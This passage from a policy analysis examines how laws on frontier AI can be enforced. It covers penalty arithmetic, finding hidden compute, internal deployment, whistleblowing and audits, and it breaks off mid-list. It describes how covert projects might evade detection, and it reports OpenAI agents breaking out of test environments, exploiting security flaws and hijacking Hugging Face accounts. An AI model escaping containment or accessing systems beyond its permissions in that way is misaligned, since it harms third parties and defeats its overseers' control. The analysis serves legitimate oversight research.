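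A federal act that replaced the state rules with weak or slow ones would remove duties that companies already have, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal act with real powers would still be better than the two state laws, which can't stop a release. It could also apply the same rules in every state, so that a developer's duties no longer depended on a connection to California or New York.

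### What triggers a duty

Legislators have to decide which developers a law covers before they know which ones are dangerous. They can define the group by the compute used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by the kind of company that builds it, and each choice misses different developers.

A compute trigger is easy to apply in advance, but it misses developers who can build capable models with little compute. Ball puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. Counting that as a fourfold saving, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, which is below even the European threshold. Ball also objects that a fixed threshold covers more small firms every year as large training runs become common. The same threshold can therefore burden a harmless company whose model is inefficient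 and miss a dangerous one whose model is efficient.

Which developers a law covers also depends on how it counts compute. Developers now give models much of their reasoning ability in a second stage of training, and Ball points out that many older thresholds failed to cover the resulting models. California and New York include this later training in the total. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, enough compute to meet the threshold themselves. A small group that retrains a downloaded open-weight model uses far less than that.

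A capability trigger deals better with efficient models. *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are great enough, on the Commission's own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A small model like Alibaba's QwQ-32B could in principle qualify this way. But somebody has to know what the model can do. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but when a company keeps a model to itself, officials depend on the company's own tests. They won't hear about a covert developer's model at all.

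Ball would regulate the company instead. A model can change almost weekly, and some researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, so it may become hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A rule for the whole company could cover its security and research practices and all its models, including those it uses only internally. This fits the incidents of 2026, since an unreleased model carried out most of the activity in OpenAI's case. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), where they suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rule applies. That test would cover a rich start-up that SB 53 treats as small because it has no revenue. It would still miss small groups that build on other people's models, as well as government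 laboratories, which aren't companies.

Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. This makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, but a military laboratory may have no outside users.

Legislators can also combine triggers, either by accepting any one of them or by requiring them all. In the EU, a model normally comes under the rules if it uses enough compute or is designated because of its abilities, so one test can catch a model that the other misses. California and New York apply their main duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This spares small companies, as the legislators intended, but any developer below either threshold avoids those duties.

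### How large a penalty has to be

Even a developer that the law clearly covers may decide that breaking it is worth the price. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Let *G* be what a developer gains from a violation, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine, and *L* any other losses, such as seized hardware. A violation then brings *G* and costs *p*(*F* + *L*) on average. A developer that cares only about the average result complies when

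*G* < *p*(*F* + *L*).

If violating a rule is worth $500 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine and other losses must exceed $2.5 billion to make the violation unprofitable. If the chance of being caught were 50%, $1 billion would cancel the gain. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $500 million is less than four days' sales, so avoiding even a short delay could be worth that much.

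The largest fines in the three statutes deter only gains below these amounts when the chance of being caught is 20%, assuming a single violation and no other losses:

| Law | Largest fine | Largest gain it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $200 billion | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |

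The fines in the two state laws are far too small to deter a company that could gain $500 million by breaking them. New York would have to penalise more than 830 separate violations to reach $2.5 billion, and restoring California's original $10 million maximum would make little difference. The European fine is large enough by itself only if the company's turnover is above about $83 billion, so it is a much stronger deterrent to a company like Meta than to a specialised AI firm with a similar model.

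This comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, because their laws mostly prohibit offences that would save a developer little money. Writing and publishing a safety framework might cost a large developer a few million dollars, and anyone can check whether the document is on its website, so *p* is close to 1. Fines for each missing document, along with the embarrassment, could well be enough to secure compliance. A developer that hides an incident may gain much more and have a small chance of being caught. A low maximum fine therefore works better for visible duties than for hidden ones. Developers also have more to gain from breaking strict laws. A company that obeyed a ban on superintelligence would give up the whole product, so enforcing the ban would take far more than enforcing a rule about paperwork.

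*L* can be much larger than *F*. The Commission can have a model withdrawn, which could cost a company its European sales, and for many companies that would hurt more than losing 3% of turnover. A developer could also lose its advanced chips, which Belfield would make conditional on accepting oversight. At the earlier assumed price of $25,000 each, 300,000 chips are worth $7.5 billion, three times the loss that the example requires. However, none of the three statutes provides for taking away a developer's chips.

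Becker's condition assumes that the violator can pay. A start-up worth $1 billion can't lose $2.5 billion, even if the statute allows a fine that large. With a 20% chance of being caught, the most it can expect to lose is $200 million, and raising the fine above $1 billion doesn't increase that amount.

The condition also assumes that the violator weighs the penalty as a business would, which states often don't. A state may build a dangerous model for its army because it fears losing a war, and a foreign court can't easily collect a fine from it. An ideologue may believe that publishing powerful AI is a duty, or that building it will save the world, and accept a fine or even prison. Taking away such a person's computers can still work, because it doesn't depend on fear of punishment.

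The model may not fit some companies, even if they want money. A firm might expect the first developer of superintelligence to win $10 trillion, and believe that skipping a safety review would raise its own chance of winning by one percentage point. Skipping the review would then be worth $100 billion to the firm, and with a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion to deter it. The firm may also expect that no government will be able to make it pay once it has won. In that case, a larger fine would not deter it, but a higher chance of early discovery might, because officials could stop the project before it won.

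## Finding hidden computing facilities

Officials can stop a hidden project early only if somebody finds it. The third premise of the argument is that nobody can find it. This premise matters most for the covert violator, which declares nothing. Whether it is true depends largely on how many chips the project needs and whose territory they are in.

### Checking a list, and checking what is missing from it

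Inspectors have to check both correctness and completeness. For AI, correctness means that the chips in a declared data centre do only the work their owner reported, and completeness means that every chip able to contribute to a forbidden training run is on record.

Checking that a list of computing facilities is complete is much harder than checking that its entries are correct, because the inspector has no address to start from. Every address missing from the list has to be considered, and an inspector who finds one building empty learns very little about the next.

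In the 1980s, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors, even though it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors regularly went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones they had been visiting. One of Iraq's main methods used huge magnets to separate uranium. The United States had abandoned this technique after the Second World War, and Western intelligence agencies had not been looking for it.

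In 1997 the IAEA approved a remedy called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that can reveal enrichment years later. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary. Iran began applying it in 2003 and stopped in 2006.

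AI inspectors would be worse off in one respect, because a chip leaves no residue to show that someone trained a model in the room a year ago. Inspectors would have to find the computers while they were still running or track them from the factory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. The largest group of measures was aimed at ensuring that monitored facilities comply. The proposals paid less attention to finding hidden facilities and stopping new chips from reaching them. If a government could reliably track every new chip, it would need to search only once, for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls.

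### What satellites can see

A large AI data centre is easy to spot from above because its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of fan-topped cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They can also estimate how much power the building uses from the number and size of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At other sites where analysts had a reference value, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it.

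Analysts often have a lead, such as a news report, before they start looking through images. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through images of the relevant county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A covert developer would try to avoid leaving such leads.

Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not hidden, because the analysts look for the biggest sites first and mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024. But they warn that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips and yet have no obvious cooling fans outside.

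Satellite images are better for watching a known site than for finding an unknown one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. An image from October, after complaints and a new permit for 15, showed 12. Images like these are quite good for checking a company's claims or its compliance with permits at a known site. But the same analysis warns that people may not be able to find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

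Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large facilities. They conclude that, if nobody is trying to hide them, facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable. Below that size detection gets much harder, mainly because the cooling equipment becomes ordinary:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres this large or larger, worldwide |
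|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10,000-chip facility stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

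The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one analyst, Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 tested a program for recognising data centres. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10. Four misses are weak evidence even for the smallest sites, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller facilities.

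The test may also overstate what satellites can do at the larger size. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than picking it out from all the other buildings in a country. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and if a program wrongly flagged just 1% of them, someone would have to check 59,000. Photographing the whole country once would cost nearly $150 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Governments with their own satellites can avoid much of that cost. Heat-sensing satellites may also help, and one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

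Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can fully rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A hidden project in this range could be serious, because 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in nine or ten months, and 100,000 would reach it in about a month.

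### Counting the chips

Investigators can also trace chips from manufacturers to buyers, since only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on this approach rather than on detecting secret data centres. One of their reasons is that developers may stop needing a single large building but will still need chips.

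Koopmanschap and Barten use public information to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They start with 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

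These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would be different because chips vary in speed.

A million H100-equivalents could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days, so the upper limit isn't very reassuring by itself. But if they were all H100s in one place, they would need around a gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, an Amazon site in Indiana that draws 1,037 megawatts. It seems very unlikely that anyone has hidden another site of that size. The missing chips are more likely to be spread among many owners, most of whom haven't announced what they bought.

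The ownership figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates of chip purchases. It records which company owns the chips, not where they are or what they are used for, and it counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the estimate for unnamed "Other" owners was about a million H100-equivalents too high until 15 April, because Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. That error was as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. Epoch AI did not add an estimate of smuggled chips until two weeks after the correction.

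The accounts would need to be accurate to about one part in 2,000 to rule out one hidden facility with 10,000 chips. Estimates based on company earnings are far less precise than that, though a register of individual chips might be precise enough. The present figures are more useful for deciding where to look. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and auditors could ask each of them where its chips are. Most of the remaining effort could then go to the other 30%, or about 6 million H100-equivalents.

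### Reading the electricity records

Satellite imagery and chip accounting are better at finding large projects than small ones. A developer can also, at extra cost, split one training run across many sites that are each too small to notice from above. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity companies could help find such sites in the United States.

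The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100 chips, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, would let anyone keep unregistered. It is more than 600 times smaller than the facilities that satellites can detect in most cases. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about one kilowatt, and cooling brings the site's total to about 26 kilowatts. That is about as much as 20 average American homes, which use 1.2 kilowatts each, so it is very unlikely that anyone could run the site unnoticed on a home electricity meter.

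That leaves businesses. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so average power use alone doesn't identify an AI site. A customer's load factor, which is its average load divided by its peak load, is more revealing. It is about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night, and close to 1 for computers that train day and night.

Parshall looked for ordinary buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts whose electricity use might resemble an AI site's. In a set of 796 real buildings, six had a load factor (average power divided by peak power) above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, only seven or eight out of 492,000 did. The real buildings were mostly public or university buildings, so the model may be more representative. But even if the rate among the real buildings held nationally,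 inspectors would have only about 3,700 innocent buildings to check. Most of the data already exists, since about 85% of commercial customers have smart meters that record electricity use at least every hour.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that some 4,000 sites were doing this at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. BC Hydro, the local utility, was probably catching around a tenth of the thieves each year. It then installed smart meters and analysed the readings. It also used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the electricity it sent down each line with the total on its customers' bills. It reports that theft fell by more than 80%.

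The success is encouraging, but comparing supply with bills reveals only electricity that nobody pays for. The cannabis growers were stealing electricity, whereas an AI developer can pay its bill. BC Hydro also introduced this comparison when theft was already falling, so most of the credit belongs to the smart meters and the analysis of their data. The company had a strong reason to look for theft because it was losing around 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, and none of the laws on frontier models in California, New York or the European Union requires it to.

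Other crackdowns have been less successful. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and ordered officials to search for abnormal electricity use. Its recorded share of Bitcoin mining fell almost to zero by August but was back above 22% in September, which Cambridge researchers attributed to underground mining. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, but an official at the state electricity company estimated that about 700,000 were still running. Both governments had authority over the grid and faced few of the legal limits that would apply in the United States. But many of the miners were small and independent, so finding one did not necessarily lead to the others. A single AI project's sites have to work together, so the first one that inspectors find may contain evidence about the rest.

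Instruments further up the grid could in principle detect a site switching on, or the regular rise and fall in power use as a model trains. In Parshall's tests, this worked well in some places and poorly in others, and it produced too many false alarms for national use. One false alarm a day on each of the country's roughly 200,000 local supply lines would give inspectors about 6 million a month.

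### People who notice

Many discoveries start with a report from a person. In 2013, British electricity suppliers got 26% of their leads about stolen power from meter readers and another 24% from tip-offs, the police and similar sources. Only 8% came from data analysis. Tip-offs are often wrong, though. In 2024, the Spanish utility Endesa made about 17,500 inspections after tips from the public and found just over 3,500 cases of fraud, a success rate of 20%, compared with about 17% for all its inspections.

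A hidden AI project would depend on a number of people keeping quiet. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would need about 130 sites of 16 chips each, according to Parshall. Each site would need a hands-on repair roughly once a year, so the project would need at least one or two technicians in total. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. If 200 people know something and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%, compared with 18% if 20 people know.

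These percentages are invented, and people in the same project are not independent, since the same loyalty or fear affects all of them. A state can also make talking much riskier. If its secrecy laws cut each person's chance of talking to 0.1%, a project with 200 people would be no more likely to leak than the one with 20. A small facility employs fewer people, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to leave fewer public traces. Human sources are therefore most likely to expose the big private projects that satellites might find anyway. They could still help a lot in finding a large state project if the state has hidden the building but not everyone who works there.

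### How many buildings to inspect

Load records can't single out a site that uses only a small part of a larger customer's electricity. Inspectors would have to visit buildings that could hold such a site, though they would need to visit far fewer than all of them.

Suppose a project uses 100 sites, and inspectors visit a randomly chosen share *f* of all the candidate buildings. Each site escapes a visit with probability 1 − *f*, so all 100 escape with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>100</sup>. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

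1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>100</sup>.

If inspectors visit 1% of the buildings, the chance is 63%. At 3%, it is about 95%. Parshall estimates that around 235,000 American buildings could hide a 16-chip site, so inspecting 3% would take about 7,000 visits, or 3,500 a year if inspectors have two years.

Splitting a project into more sites makes each one less conspicuous, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. With only 13 sites, inspectors choosing at random would need to visit about 21% of the candidates for the same 95% chance, and with just one site they would need to visit 95%. But a single site would have to be much bigger, so far fewer buildings could hide it. For a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, it would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Parshall counts around fifty industrial sites in the country that draw enough power to hide a site that size, and treats anything above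 about 10 megawatts as easy to see by satellite. Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten for the satellite claim, so it isn't independent support for their figure.

Inspectors wouldn't know in advance how a project had divided its chips, so they would have to cover every possibility. Parshall estimates how many visits a year that would take to find at least one site within two years:

| Size of training run | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
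|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall describes the burden as similar in many scenarios, but in this table only the smallest runs require close to 30,000 inspections or more.

The estimates for larger runs are probably too low because they assume that every visit to the right building succeeds and that load records reveal every site using a large share of its building's electricity. If only half of those visits succeeded, inspectors would need about twice as many. In a test on real meter data, the simplest screening method missed roughly a fifth of such sites, and allowing for this about doubles the number of visits again. Together, the corrections would raise the number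 of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run from 6,700 to around 27,000. On that basis, 30,000 visits a year is a reasonable planning figure. Parshall says AI largely wrote the appendices that contain these corrections, and nobody has measured how often a visit would succeed.

The two-year period assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. At today's pace, Parshall calculates, a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. A shorter run would give inspectors less time, but the developer would need more sites to finish it. For runs spread over many sites, these effects roughly cancel out, so the number of visits a year stays about the same.

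How high the chance of discovery needs to be depends on what the developer stands to gain. In Parshall's version of the calculation, a violator keeps the gain only if it escapes, so it takes the risk whenever the chance of being caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

A developer that expects to gain nine times what it would lose if caught will go ahead unless the chance of being caught exceeds 90%. This is a reason to aim for a 95% or 99% chance of detection. Going from 95% to 99% takes less than one and a half times as many visits.

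Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each visit cost $5,000, which is only a guess, 30,000 visits a year would cost $150 million. That is the price of 6,000 H100s at the $25,000 each assumed earlier.

### Where the records run out

Parshall's analysis covers grid power and excludes sites that generate their own. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider off-grid power a serious weakness of electricity monitoring. This weakness may grow as more ordinary data centres build their own power plants, because having one will then look less suspicious.

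Privacy is another limit, because meter readings that reveal an AI site can also reveal a good deal about innocent customers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of households that used more than a set amount of electricity, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. American law protects businesses from searches less strictly than it protects homes, and officials can sometimes get administrative warrants to inspect businesses. Screening only commercial meters would therefore be easier to defend in court. It would also miss few sites, because a 16-chip site is very unlikely to be in a home.

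The most serious limit is that inspectors must be able to trust the records and enter the buildings. In the United States, Congress could arrange both. Elsewhere, the country's government would have to agree, and a government hiding a military laboratory controls the electricity company and can refuse inspectors entry. The Additional Protocol has the same weakness. Satellites and intelligence agencies can search without permission, but they work best for finding big facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

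The chance of discovery, *p*, therefore varies widely even among covert violators. For a private American project that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a determined government could probably raise *p* to 90% or more, though it would first have to create an inspectorate and the necessary legal powers. Without them, *p* depends mostly on luck and informers. For a state that hides 10,000 chips on its own territory, public evidence gives no good reason to expect a high *p*. The claim that nobody can find hidden facilities may be close to the truth for such a state, but it is too strong in general.

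### When less computing power is enough

Every figure in this section depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, as Ball describes, a model that takes 30,000 H100s three months to train today would need only 7,500 next year and about 1,900 the year after. The facility required would fall below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip line in less than ten months. In two years, its cooling equipment would look from above much like that of a hospital or hotel.

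Chip accounts would become less useful too. A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents could supply about 33 projects that each need 30,000 chips, or more than 500 that each need 1,900. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, so a site equivalent to 16 H100s might draw 15 to 18 kilowatts instead of 26 and stand out less in the load records.

Random inspections would become much less effective if projects needed less computing power. At Ball's rate, the computing power required would fall tenfold in about 20 months. That would cut the number of 16-chip sites a project needs from about 130 to 13, and raise the number of visits required each year, before any of the corrections, from 6,700 to 40,000. The project would also need fewer technicians, so fewer people could report it.

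Parshall's treaty scenario assumes a slower pace, with restrictions holding improvements in algorithms to 50% a year. The same tenfold fall would then take nearly six years, and the 30,000-chip project would stay above the 10,000-chip line for a little under three years. Inspectors would gain that extra time only if governments also managed to restrict research into better algorithms, which needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and would be even harder to find.

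## Hidden work inside known companies

A developer can do secret work in a known building. Outsiders may know where a company's data centres are and roughly how many chips they hold, but not what the chips are doing. For such a developer, the third premise becomes a claim that outsiders can't learn what happens inside the company.

### Models the public never uses

Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and sometimes never sell them. This is called internal deployment. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months. A year later, another unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let a nonprofit research lab study at least one model that exists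 only inside the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

A rule triggered by release takes effect too late for models that companies use internally. If a company uses a model internally for six months before anyone outside receives it, the June order's 30-day review covers only the last of those months. If the company never releases the model, the review never starts. California's confidential summaries of internal risks fill part of this gap, but the company writes them itself.

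Internal use can also speed up a company's research without outsiders noticing. Staff from METR worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the old pace, a model that Anthropic kept to itself for six months could be ahead of its public models by what used to be a year of progress.

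### What insiders can report

A company's own staff are the people most likely to know about a hidden model. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to silence them by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

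This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the chips running may know more about a secret model than the safety team does, but would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees only if they report a suspected violation of the law, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

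The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They wouldn't have to show that the danger could reach California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Someone who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and could later sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

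When few people know about a hidden model, the number of them protected by law can greatly affect the chance that someone reports it. Suppose 30 employees know, five of them on the safety team, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 26%. If legal protection raises each safety team member's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 40%. If it raises all 30 employees' chances to 5%, the overall chance is 79%. These figures are invented, but they show why a law that covers only safety staff may be too narrow.

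Protecting employees who raise concerns doesn't ensure that executives will listen. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, warning that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

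Other evidence suggests that the warnings were justified. According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the attack that it had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for weaknesses since May.

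These two employees had already spoken up, but they lacked someone outside the company with the power to act. SB 53 would have let them go to the Attorney General if the poor monitoring amounted to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's own framework. The Attorney General's staff would then have had to judge how serious the warning was. That could be difficult, because security complaints were not new at OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised them before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

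OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn may have made its staff more reluctant to talk. The company said that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more specific reasons.

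Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, and said the company cited his communication with METR as the reason for firing him. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But as a private organisation, METR isn't among the recipients that SB 53 lists, so an employee who tells an outside auditor too much may have less legal protection than one who tells the Attorney General.

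### What the company shows an auditor

An auditor can ask questions that employees haven't thought to raise, but usually sees only what the company agrees to show. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

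Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can also read selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

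OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the models that release-based rules miss. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which is useful if the committee is willing to overrule executives.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair.

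METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report put the company's central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned of that disagreement without an auditor.

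The public can't check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a research shortcut could make the race more dangerous. But readers have to trust METR, since it could describe the removed evidence only in general terms.

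Neither METR nor Transluce took payment for this work, although the companies supplied free computing. The auditors that companies are to hire by 31 December under the White House accord will have the more ordinary conflict of interest of being paid by the companies they audit. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A government could run AI audits in much the same way and fund them with a levy on developers.

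Paying auditors independently doesn't help if the company still chooses the evidence. Suppose it has 20 sets of test records, two of which reveal a serious problem. If the company picks five to show, the auditor may see neither. An auditor who picks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the two, and picking ten raises the chance to 76%. But random selection works only if the auditor can choose from all 20 sets and the company hasn't altered them.

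### A record the company can't rewrite

A company can be stopped from altering its records, without having to reveal them, if it gives inspectors a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. A company that hands over a hash today has committed itself to the file's contents, even if inspectors don't ask about the file until next year.

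Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this idea to a whole data centre. In their design, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, every cable to the outside world passes through a monitoring device. The process has four steps:

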